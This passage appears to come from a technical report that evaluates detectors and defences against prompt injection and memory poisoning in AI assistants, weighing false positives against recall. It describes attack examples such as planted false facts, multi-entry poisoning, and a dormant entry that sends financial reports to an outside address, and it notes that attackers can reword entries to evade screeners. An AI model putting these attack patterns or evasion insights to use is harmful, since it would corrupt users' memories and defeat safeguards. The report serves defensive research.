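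One reason is that the harmless half of the standard test is easy. It consists mostly of paraphrased everyday instructions, and the DeBERTa-v3 detector flags only 1.2% of them. A detector can do well on this test by treating words such as "disregard" and "system prompt" as signs of an attack, because in its data they usually are.

Another reason is that attacks make up 53% of the standard test. Even if the detector had flagged 31.4% of the harmless texts there too, its F1 score would have fallen only to about 0.87, which many readers would still consider good. Yet the ratio of its recall to its false positive rate falls from about 75 on ordinary text to about 3 on the public texts about security and related topics.

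Raising the threshold does not solve the problem of false positives, because the detector gave about 32% of the harmless texts a score of 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above and false positives on the public texts at 10% or below. DeBERTa-v3's lowest false positive rate while meeting the F1 requirement was 22.6%.

Adding training data reduced false positives substantially only on texts that resembled the new examples. Shire and Kim retrained the detector with 419 extra harmless examples about security, which resembled the texts written to be difficult but not the public texts. False positives fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the difficult texts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones.

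Li and Liu trained a detector to reduce false positives. They fed a detector every word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, noted which ones it flagged, and retrained it with 1,000 harmless sentences built around those fragments. False positives on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, with no loss of recall. However, the same language model wrote both the extra training sentences and the NotInject sentences, so the improvement may not carry over fully to text written by people.

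The rates in *PIDS-Bench* should not be read as forecasts, because Shire and Kim chose texts likely to cause mistakes, all of them in English, and tested single prompts instead of memory entries. The choice of texts can change the rate greatly. ProtectAI's detector flags about 4% of the ordinary texts and synthetic memories, 8% of the public texts about security and related topics, and 41% to 43% of sentences written to resemble attacks.

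### Which harmless entries get flagged

Notes about security are at obvious risk of being wrongly flagged, because people who discuss attacks use the same words as attackers. In *PIDS-Bench*, the words that push the word-frequency model's score towards "attack" include "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "hidden". The model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, mistaking it for an attack. Even the study's simple keyword rules, which caught only 3.5% of real injections, flagged 23% of the difficult harmless texts.

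Password-like strings cause a different sort of mistake, as with the 109 refused rounds of conversation. The affected entries are likely to be technical notes about servers, accounts and settings.

Standing instructions are a harder problem for memory than for other uses of these detectors. "Always answer in French" is a legitimate memory, but it is also an instruction meant to control the model in later sessions, and an attack might be described the same way. One of the filters that Gao and colleagues tested looks for attempts to "introduce standing instructions". If applied literally, this filter would block many of the preferences that memory is meant to store.

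The closest measurement is in *PIDS-Bench*, where the DeBERTa-v3 detector flagged 59% of public texts with an explicit instruction structure, such as "act as a..." or "run the following script", and 25% of those without one. The gap remained when Shire and Kim compared texts from the same collection, so differences between collections do not fully explain it. If the same pattern holds for memory entries, the detector is more likely to flag "Act as my Spanish tutor on weekday mornings" than "The user is learning Spanish", although both record much the same preference.

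Unusual formatting can also increase false positives. Shire and Kim took 333 texts from their difficult harmless set and changed only the presentation. The DeBERTa-v3 detector had flagged 38% of the full set in its original form. It flagged 72% of the 333 texts when they were wrapped in JSON, a common format for structured data. It flagged 80% when other text surrounded them and 92% when they began with a prefix resembling a system prompt. Memory systems often store entries as structured records, so a screener that checks the whole record may produce more false positives than one that checks only the sentence inside it.

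Filters that look for statistically odd text can do even more damage. Gao and colleagues tested one that rejects entries with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds hard to predict. With no attack under way, the filter reduced the assistant's accuracy from 94.4% to 61.3%. They note that such a filter can remove web addresses, server names, code and configuration values, which are stored partly because they are hard to guess. It can also miss a well-written lie, because the text can be very predictable.

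### Why an average rate hides the worst-affected users

Some users store more of these kinds of text than others, so they get more false positives. In *PIDS-Bench*, the word-frequency model flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts, about 1% of the harmless financial texts, 0.4% of the harmless code and none of the harmless medical texts. Although the average across the four fields is just under 7%, a lawyer would find the screener unusable.

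A very low average false positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users who each save 30 harmless entries a year. Twenty of them work in security, and the screener flags 40% of their entries but only 0.1% of everyone else's. It wrongly flags about 270 of the 30,000 entries, or 0.9%, and nearly 90% of those belong to the security workers. Each security worker loses about 12 memories a year, while about 97% of the other users lose none.

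If the same 0.9% of entries were flagged at random, about a quarter of users would have at least one entry flagged in the year, but hardly anyone would have more than two. Most users would never learn that the screener makes mistakes. When the flags are uneven, the assistant repeatedly forgets things about one part of a person's life and remembers everything else.

Trying again may not help, because a detector that flags a harmless note with high confidence will probably also flag a slightly reworded version and the next note on the same subject. To find the users affected, an operator would have to calculate the false positive rate for each user or type of work, for example by counting how many people lose more than a tenth of their entries.

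## What does a wrong flag cost the user?

Someone whose assistant makes 5 memory writes a day builds up about 1,800 entries a year. With a false positive rate of 1%, the screener wrongly flags about 18 of them, or one every 20 days. If all 10 million daily writes in the running example came from people like this, there would be 2 million of them, and each would have a malicious entry flagged about once in 60 years on average.

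How much those 18 mistakes harm the user depends on what the entries contained and what the system does with entries it flags. The false positive rate counts all mistakes equally, but an assistant that forgets a preference for short answers is slightly annoying, while one that forgets a nut allergy could be dangerous.

### Silent rejection

If the assistant discards flagged entries without telling anyone, the user suffers nearly all the harm from a wrong flag. They may not notice for months, since nothing goes wrong until the assistant needs the missing entry. Even then, the failure looks like ordinary forgetfulness, so they are unlikely to report it as a screening error. The mistake hardly affects the operator, which makes silent rejection a tempting default.

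In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use memory, participants described being disappointed when a companion failed to use information they had deliberately given it. A screener may not have caused those failures, but a failure caused by a wrong flag would look the same to the user.

Rejecting a correction can do more harm than rejecting a new fact. Suppose Dana's email address has changed and the screener discards the update. The old address stays in memory, and the assistant keeps sending email there. The assistant's memory is now wrong, even though nobody attacked it.

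### Quarantine

Someone has to review a quarantined entry before the system can restore it. If each review takes 30 seconds, the operator would need more than 100 full-time reviewers to look for 90 attacks among the example's 100,000 or so daily flags. Those reviewers would also be reading users' private memories. If nobody reviews the queue, the user is no better off than with silent rejection. A review can also come too late, since a note about tomorrow's meeting is useless if it is restored next week.

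Reviewers may also miss many of the attacks. In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people overlook targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when only the frequency of targets changed. People could still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern, so professional training doesn't seem to remove it.

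With a miss rate of 30% to 40%, reviewers would release 27 to 36 of the 90 attacks that the screener had caught. This estimate is rough because the experiments used images, while memory reviewers read text. Targets also appeared in 1% to 30% of trials in the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, but only about 0.09% of the entries in this quarantine are attacks, so the effect could be larger here.

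Feedback can make the problem worse. In several experiments Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared or grew stronger when observers learned whether each decision was right. Reviewers who keep learning that flags were false may therefore become more reluctant to call anything an attack.

One possible remedy is to mix in short periods when targets are frequent, and to give feedback only during those periods. In earlier experiments, this made observers more willing to report targets, and the change lasted into the next stretch of rare ones. An operator could try the same thing by planting test attacks in the queue, but it may not help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that much of the research on countermeasures has found the effect hard to reduce.

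### Asking the user

Asking the user about a flagged write moves the work of judging it from the operator to the user, who is often better placed to do it. The user knows whether they want answers in French, though perhaps not whether Dana's address has changed. In the running example, the assistant would ask roughly 1,100 needless questions for every real attack it flagged.

Users may find many of these questions pointless. Participants in *MemoSync* (2026), a study in which developers helped manage a coding assistant's memory, valued having a say but wanted fewer repeated confirmations. One had told the assistant to write variable names in camelCase instead of with underscores, and felt that it should have stored the preference without asking.

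A more serious problem is that people stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from coding assistants, which ask for permission before they run commands or change files.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

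If people did equally badly with questions about memory, they would stop about 12 of the 90 attacks the screener flags each day, and the whole system's recall would fall from 90% to about 12%. Asking users would then annoy them and remove most of the protection.

That comparison may be too pessimistic. Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A chatbot user who gets one memory question every 20 days is also in a different position from a developer who has just answered 50 prompts. An agent that writes 500 working notes a day is closer to the developer's case. At the same false positive rate, it would ask about five needless questions a day on top of its other requests.

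Smaller studies suggest the same. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users turn on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. A "yes" from the user is therefore weak evidence that an entry was harmless, and an operator who counts every "yes" as a false positive will underestimate the number of attacks.

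Better questions might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing software, and people tended to accept consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. But in the same literature, a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, "Send all of Dana's email to this new address?" probably gets more thought than "Save this memory?"

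### Storing with lower trust

An assistant can store a suspicious entry with less weight instead of discarding it or asking the user about it, but the right weight is hard to choose. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi tested this kind of weighting and found that one setting gave no measurable protection and another made legitimate memories impossible to retrieve.

Aegis, the memory system in that study, ranks memories by a weighted sum. The two parts that matter here are the memory's similarity to the question and a trust value for the channel it came from. The trust value is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. The default weights are 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust. An untrusted memory therefore outranks one from the user's conversations if its similarity is higher by more than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60, or 0.175.

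The planted memories in the study scored about 0.32 higher than the genuine ones because Karunanidhi had worded them like the questions. The default weighting therefore made no detectable difference to accuracy under attack, which was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the required similarity advantage to 0.544. Similarity can't exceed 1, so an untrusted memory can never outrank a trusted one whose similarity is about 0.5 or more. The system passes on only the 15 highest-ranked memories, so if the store has at least 15 trusted memories that similar, it won't pass on any untrusted ones.

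To measure the effect of wrong flags, Karunanidhi took 120 questions, marked the memories containing their answers as untrusted and planted no attacks. Accuracy was 85.8% without trust weighting. With the stronger trust weighting, it was 4.2%, and the system retrieved none of the memories it needed. In 96.2% of its answers, the assistant said that it didn't know instead of making something up.

This experiment based a memory's trust on its channel rather than on a screener's flag, but a wrongly flagged entry would face the same penalty if the system stored it as untrusted. The user would then see the entry among their saved memories but find that the assistant never used it, which could be more confusing than an outright rejection.

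The stronger weighting did much better when the untrusted material was mostly irrelevant to the questions, raising accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. The harm from lowering trust therefore depends on how often the user needs something from an untrusted source. For an assistant that works mainly with email and documents, that could be most of the time. Karunanidhi suggests replacing the penalty with a cap on the share of retrieved memories from untrusted sources, but has not tested it.

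### What do defences cost when nobody is attacking?

*The Price of Safety*, by Pritom Bhowmik, is the most careful attempt to answer this question. Bhowmik used harmless conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of long dialogues with questions about their contents. The test covered 255 questions and the first 150 turns of each of five conversations, or 750 turns in all. The conversations contain the answers to 200 of the questions. The other 55 can't be answered from the conversations, so the right response is to decline.

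The assistant read each conversation turn by turn, stored memories and then answered the questions. It did this three times in each of six setups that differed only in the defence: none, each of four defences alone, and all four together. One language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the memories, answered the questions and ran the two defences that need a model.

- Sanitisation searches each turn for eight patterns typical of injections and blocks any match.
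- Provenance checking blocks turns that did not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks the model whether each turn is suspicious or benign, and blocks the suspicious ones.
- The reranker is a read-time filter. It takes the ten memories most similar to a question, asks the model whether to trust or drop each one, and withholds those it drops.

Sanitisation and provenance checking never fired. Provenance checking couldn't have, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the defence treated every turn as coming from the user. Its result therefore doesn't show how it would treat emails or web pages.

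Anomaly detection wrongly blocked 9 of the 2,250 turns it judged, or 0.4%. These were the same three turns in each of three runs, so this is effectively 3 mistakes in 750 turns. That is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.2%, or roughly 2 to 21 wrong flags a year for someone with 5 writes a day. The user can also lose more than one memory when a turn is blocked, because the assistant stored about 1.5 memories per turn without a defence.

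None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy on the 200 answerable questions. But the 95% intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points on either side of the estimates, so the study could easily have missed a loss of a point or two. The reranker's estimated effect was a gain of 0.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 3.8. A real loss of 2 points would mean one more wrong answer for every 50 questions, which a regular user might well notice over a year.

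Using all four defences together didn't reduce accuracy either. But the write-time defences blocked only three turns per run between them, so this was a weak test of whether their mistakes add up.

### Why accuracy can hide withheld memories

The reranker withheld memories from far more questions than you would expect from its accuracy. It dropped 169 of the 7,650 memories it judged, or 2.2%, but because the assistant retrieved ten memories for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one.

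An outside annotator examined 50 of these drops without knowing how the assistant had answered. The memory's content justified only 2 of them, and Bhowmik decided both of those because the annotator was unsure. Of the other 48 drops, 22 removed a memory irrelevant to the question and 26 removed a relevant one. The answer was right without the filter and wrong with it in only 3 of those 26 cases.

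Accuracy therefore didn't reflect most of the filter's mistakes. Many of the dropped memories didn't matter for the question. When one did matter, another memory may have contained the same information, or the assistant might have got the question wrong anyway. Accuracy also depends on which questions the test includes. If none concern food, dropping the memory of a user's nut allergy doesn't lower accuracy.

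The reranker made mistakes more than five times as often as anomaly detection did, probably in part because it had less context. Anomaly detection received a whole turn and its speaker, while the reranker received a short extracted memory without the question or the original turn. The reranker also judged each memory again at every retrieval, and dropped each rejected memory 2.4 times on average. The two defences used different prompts, so the gap may not be due to timing alone. Bhowmik suggests showing the reranker the question and the original turn, but has not tested this.

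If a write-time screener wrongly blocks a turn and keeps no copy, the information is lost. A read-time mistake is easier to repair because the memory is still in the store, and an operator can recover it by fixing the filter.

### Two ways to get the cost wrong

Anomaly detection appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points, even though it only removed harmless material. This happened because earlier messages affect what the model extracts from later ones, so blocking one turn also changes later memories. In one conversation, blocking a single turn left only 31% of the assistant's answers word for word the same as without a defence. All of them stayed the same with sanitisation, which blocked nothing.

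Separately built memory stores can also differ by chance. In another conversation, where no defence blocked anything, their accuracy still differed by up to 9 points, so Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7 points as a benefit. An operator who ran such a test only once could easily mistake a harmful screener for a useful one, or the reverse.

The other mistake was in an earlier version of the same study, which reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, GPT-4o-mini ran the reranker and wrote the answers given with it, while Gemini wrote the undefended assistant's answers. Bhowmik later ran GPT-4o-mini without any defence and found that changing the model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5 points were too few to distinguish from zero. Any test that adds a defence and changes the model at the same time mixes the two effects in this way.

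### When a defence ruins the memory

*The Price of Safety* found its small losses in everyday conversation, with defences that rarely fired. Torres and colleagues also found small losses in a more work-like setting, a simulated week of emails, meetings and calendar events. A language model scored each candidate entry on points such as its source, its usefulness and whether it contained an instruction. The strictest rules typically lowered the match between the agent's answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale.

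The result depended on the judge, though. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, even the simplest rule reduced usefulness, because the model blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately. A company that picks a small judge to save money may therefore lose legitimate memories.

The perplexity filter that Gao and colleagues tested did much more damage, cutting accuracy from 94.4% to 61.3%. Unclear answers, which matched neither the correct answer nor the attacker's, accounted for most of the loss, rising from 2.6% to 31.6% of all answers. Gao and colleagues included this filter as a diagnostic and don't recommend it for practical use. A version that combined perplexity with other signals kept accuracy at 93.2%.

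The appendix tests an even more extreme control, RejectAll, which refuses every update to memory. It blocks every attack and has a false positive rate of 100%. To measure how this affects the assistant's answers, the researchers removed a necessary fact from its background information and supplied it again as a legitimate update. With RejectAll in place, the assistant answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly.

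In the main test, by contrast, the background information already contains what the assistant needs. A filter that lets this background through unchecked could therefore block every later correction, such as a new address, and still score about 94%.

*MemLineage* (2026) compares defences that include a similarly extreme case. It stopped all three memory attacks by withholding stored memories from the agent, but the agent then completed none of the harmless tasks that relied on those memories.

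Earlier work on prompt injection also found large losses. *The Price of Safety* reports that false positives from an injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%, with no attack taking place, in AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools. The model and detector are now old, and the benchmark didn't test memory, so the figure is best read as a warning about how much a badly matched detector can reduce task success.

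### How many wrong flags is one attack worth?

One missed attack usually does more harm than one wrong flag. *MemGuard* (2026) traces 22 memories that a checker wrongly accepted and that stayed in use. The agent later retrieved 18, 12 influenced something it did, and 6 were linked to a failed task. The study concludes that wrongly accepting a memory is more serious than wrongly rejecting one.

That may well be true of individual errors, but the two kinds don't occur in equal numbers. There are roughly 1,100 wrong flags for every caught attack, and if each one makes a user spend a minute repeating themselves, users lose about 18 hours per caught attack. Most people would accept that to stop a thief from receiving a colleague's confidential email, but perhaps not to stop a company from planting a note that recommends its products. If even one of the 1,100 lost entries recorded a nut allergy,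 the harm is much greater than the lost time.

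## How many attacks are caught when false alarms are kept low?

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the screener then misses more attacks. The number of additional misses depends heavily on whether the attacks resemble the detector's training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, one detector caught 95% of the attacks in one test and 2% in another. Changing the threshold may not help catch plainly worded false statements, because a false memory can read exactly like a true one.

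### The curve of recall against false positive rate

Jacob and colleagues tested PromptGuard, Meta's original injection detector, on about 24,000 texts from the PromptShield benchmark. They tried three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the default) | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

The strictest threshold flagged about a third as many harmless texts as the default, but caught only slightly more than half as many attacks. Meta had reported catching 71% of attacks in its own tests while flagging 1% of harmless texts.

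Each threshold gives one such pair of numbers. Plotting these pairs, with the false positive rate along the bottom and recall up the side, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the screener flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. If the scores are unrelated to whether an entry is malicious, the curve is a straight diagonal, and flagging 10% of harmless entries catches 10% of attacks. A good screener's curve rises steeply at the far left.

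AUROC, the area under this curve, is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Nearly all of those rates are far too high for a write screener. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector that caught no attacks at those rates and every attack at higher ones would have an AUROC of 0.99. In the running example, half the flags would be true at a false positive rate of 9 in a million, and rates below that contribute at most 0.000009.

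Jacob and colleagues also trained their own detector, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC of 0.998 looks almost perfect. The table shows its recall at four false positive rates, and the results for the assistant in the running example if the detector did equally well on memory writes.

| False positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught per day (of 100) | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|
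| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 100,000 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 10,000 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 5,000 |

The bottom row has 95% fewer false flags than the top row but catches half as many attacks. Even in the bottom row, fewer than 1% of flags are real attacks. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same texts they used to measure recall. They write that they should have used separate data.

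A detector with a higher AUROC can also catch fewer attacks when the false positive rate is kept low. Of the five existing detectors in the study, PromptGuard had the highest AUROC, at 0.874, while InjecGuard had 0.765. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, InjecGuard caught 20% of attacks and PromptGuard caught 13%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured the recall of fifteen detectors and two language-model judges at a false positive rate of 1%. The test texts were mostly outputs from an agent's tools. None were memory entries, though many candidate entries start out as tool outputs.

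Liu used three public benchmarks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and BIPIA inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, reran the calls and counted an output as malicious if it had changed. The table shows recall for seven of the detectors and both judges.

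| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
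| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of good results on others. PIGuard, whose scores matched InjecGuard's on every text Liu tried, is the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches roughly three quarters of the AgentDojo attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. With the threshold raised so that it flags only 1% of the harmless outputs, it catches almost none of the attacks.

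Liu attributes PIGuard's success on BIPIA to its training data, which contains 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. The test attacks were not in that data, but they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables.

Training a detector on an attack's wording doesn't seem to help it catch that attack when the surrounding text is unfamiliar. Liu planted 62 different attack instructions in the product names that τ-bench's tools return. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. A detector trained on chat prompts might therefore do poorly on the terse notes that assistants write for themselves, even if its training data included the attack.

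The results for Horizon-Labs support the same explanation. Liu searched five of its training sources and found none of the benchmarks' attacks, but those sources contain many instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Horizon-Labs scores highest on both agent benchmarks but catches well under half of the attacks in BIPIA.

Some attacks are hard for nearly all of these detectors to catch. When the injected instruction in BIPIA was to do an unrelated, harmless task, PIGuard caught 93% of cases, and no other detector or judge caught more than 39%. The judges are small, older models, and Liu used a single prompt that was mainly about unwanted actions, so a newer model with a broader prompt might do better.

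In one of Liu's experiments, giving the Sheltron detector the user's request as extra input raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. The developers don't document this use of the input, so the model may not handle it well. Still, a team that compared only AUROC would have chosen the version that catches fewer attacks at that false positive rate.

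Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, which favours the detectors. The samples are also small. The AgentDojo set has 585 harmless outputs, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about six false alarms. The set is too small to measure recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which would still mean 1,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found a similar loss of recall on unfamiliar text. They trained several detectors on 694 texts from three public collections, then tested them on held-out texts from the same collections and on three unfamiliar sets. The table shows DeBERTa's results, averaged over three selections of the training texts.

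| Test texts | Harmless texts | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 40 | 0.986 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful requests and everyday instructions | 384 | 0.854 | 34% | 52% | 59% |
| Injections and NotInject's harmless sentences | 339 | 0.878 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| Qualifire injection benchmark | 1,993 | 0.815 | 10% | 29% | 45% |

The familiar test has so few harmless texts that one false alarm makes the false-alarm rate 2.5%, so its figure for a 1% rate is very uncertain. The Qualifire figure is the lowest and the most reliable, because it comes from by far the largest set. On the Qualifire texts, another detector, which switched between several models, had an AUROC of 0.77 and caught no attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

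The small training set may explain part of the weakness. When Jacob and colleagues increased their training data from 1,000 texts to 20,000, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 62% to 95%. AUROC rose only from 0.981 to 0.998, so AUROC alone would barely have shown the improvement.

### An attack that the screener never refused

All of these results concern attacks that contain instructions. *Utility Under Attack* instead tested false-fact poisoning, using 120 questions from LongMemEval, a public set of questions about long chat histories. Each question had its own history of about 250 short exchanges. Given a question and its true answer, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. In one, the assistant tells the user that they have 15 Spotify playlists, when they have 20.

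The attack produced 360 false memories, 1.2% of the store. Karunanidhi did not refine their wording after the first draft. The assistant's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis's four-stage screener blocked none of the 360, although the same pipeline can catch 83% of indirect injections while flagging 3.5% of the harmless sentences in NotInject.

The false memories resembled the questions so closely that one of them ranked first in every search, and three of the 15 memories the assistant read before answering each question were false. This assumes that the attacker knows what the user will ask. An attacker who had to guess would probably do less damage, but their false statements would be no easier to screen.

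With no refusals among 360 entries, the true recall could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering the threshold would raise recall but also flag more harmless entries. If true and false statements get similar scores, the ROC curve is close to the diagonal, and catching 90 of the running example's 100 attacks would mean flagging about 9 million harmless writes a day. Karunanidhi reports refusals but not scores, so the experiment doesn't show the whole curve. But the text alone probably gives a screener no way to tell whether 15 playlists or 20 is correct.

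### What else could reveal a false entry?

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not solve this problem. An injection contains a command, which a rule or a trained model can detect, but the false sentence about 15 playlists has the same grammar, vocabulary and tone as the true version. To reject it, the screener would need access to the user's actual number of playlists, and Karunanidhi says that with that access it wouldn't need the memory.

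The first part of this argument is convincing for a screener that is given only the entry. The last step goes too far, because the system may have the missing fact somewhere else. A company directory may list Dana's real address, and a language model can supply many public facts. In the playlist case, the true number was already in the assistant's memory, but Aegis screened the new entry without comparing it with the old one. Karunanidhi's own conclusion is the more careful one that detecting falsity "generally requires external grounding beyond the text being screened".

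Comparing entries also has limits. A conflict between two memories doesn't show which one is right, and some conflicts are legitimate updates, since people add playlists and change their email addresses. In LongMemEval, 78 of the 500 questions test whether an assistant keeps up with changed facts, and an assistant whose screener refused every contradiction would fail many of them. If the false statement concerns something new, there may be no earlier memory to compare it with.

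### Three levels of memory attack

Gao and colleagues tested several defences that do use more than the entry's text. Their benchmark, MemPoison, has 1,227 attack cases, which they ran on ten language models and three designs of memory. They divide the attacks into three levels:

- Level 1 is a single harmful entry. For example, it says that a company's software service has moved to a web address that the attacker controls.
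- Level 2 spreads the attack over several entries that each look plausible. One says that there are two versions of the service, another that the new version is faster, and a third gives its address. The harm appears only when the assistant retrieves the pieces together.
- Level 3 is an entry that does nothing until a particular situation arises. For example, it tells the assistant to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

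The table shows the corruption rate, which is the share of attack tests in which the assistant's answer matched what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | All attacks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| PromptGuard | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Novelty filter | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
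| Language-model judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combined defence | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check shows how much earlier memories can help. It compares a candidate entry with trusted memories and adds up a risk score:

risk = 0.45 × shared words + 0.35 × conflicting details + 0.20 × language of change

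Conflicting details include different email or web addresses, and language of change means words such as "update" or "replace". The check rejects any entry whose risk is above 0.58, which reduced the corruption rate for level 1 attacks from 45.4% to 4.8%.

A genuine correction scores much the same under this formula. Suppose the user says, "Update Dana's email address", and gives a new one. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, the conflicting address and the word "update" contribute 0.55. The check then rejects the entry if even 7% of its words overlap with the old memory.

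Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time defences are much weaker against levels 2 and 3, because the harm isn't yet visible when the assistant stores the entry. That fits the consistency check, which removed 89% of the corruption at level 1 but only 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. It fits the language-model judge less well. The judge, Qwen3-8B, sees the entry, its source and a short summary of what is already in memory, and it removed 73% at level 1, 57% at level 2 and 75% at level 3. Its higher corruption rate at level 3 therefore mostly reflects how well those attacks work without a defence. The judge's result at level 3 isn't very surprising, since an instruction to send financial reports to an outside address looks suspicious as soon as someone reads it.

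Level 2 attacks are harder to recognise, but they can also fail more easily. The assistant retrieved only three memories for each question, so losing one piece could break the attack. This probably explains why source weighting, which only lowers the ranking of memories from less trusted sources, does so much better at level 2 than elsewhere. Level 2 attacks succeeded more often when an undefended assistant was allowed to retrieve more memories.

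The combined defence uses the consistency check and the novelty filter at write time, then source weighting at retrieval. Its corruption rate of 10.7% is the lowest in the table, but not all of that improvement comes from screening writes.

These results also don't show how many attacks the defences would catch with few false alarms, because Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds to aim for a false positive rate of about 15%. Even so, the write-time defences blocked only 40% of level 1 attacks on average. At that false positive rate, an attack would be less than three times as likely to be flagged as a harmless entry, so a flagged entry would be almost as likely to be harmless as an unflagged one.

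Two features of the benchmark raise the corruption rates. Human reviewers removed many level 1 cases while building it, often because the attack was too obvious, so a screener would probably do better against crude attempts. The scoring program also counted as corrupted some answers that human annotators considered ambiguous. But attackers who know how a screener works can reword their entries so that it scores them lower, so recall against a determined attacker is likely to be worse than in any of these tests.

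## How should the threshold be chosen and checked?

An operator who knew how common attacks were, and how much harm each kind of mistake did, could calculate the best threshold directly. The base rate of attacks is usually unknown, so it is easier to decide what share of harmless entries can acceptably be flagged and set the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds. To confirm that a screener wrongly flags at most 1 harmless entry in 100,000, an operator has to run it on about 300,000 of them.

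### Weighing a missed attack against a wrong flag

Suppose a candidate entry has probability *q* of being malicious. Storing it risks the harm of a missed attack, and flagging it risks the harm of a wrong flag. Flagging does less harm on average when the odds of an attack, *q* / (1 − *q*), are greater than the harm of a wrong flag divided by the harm of a missed attack.

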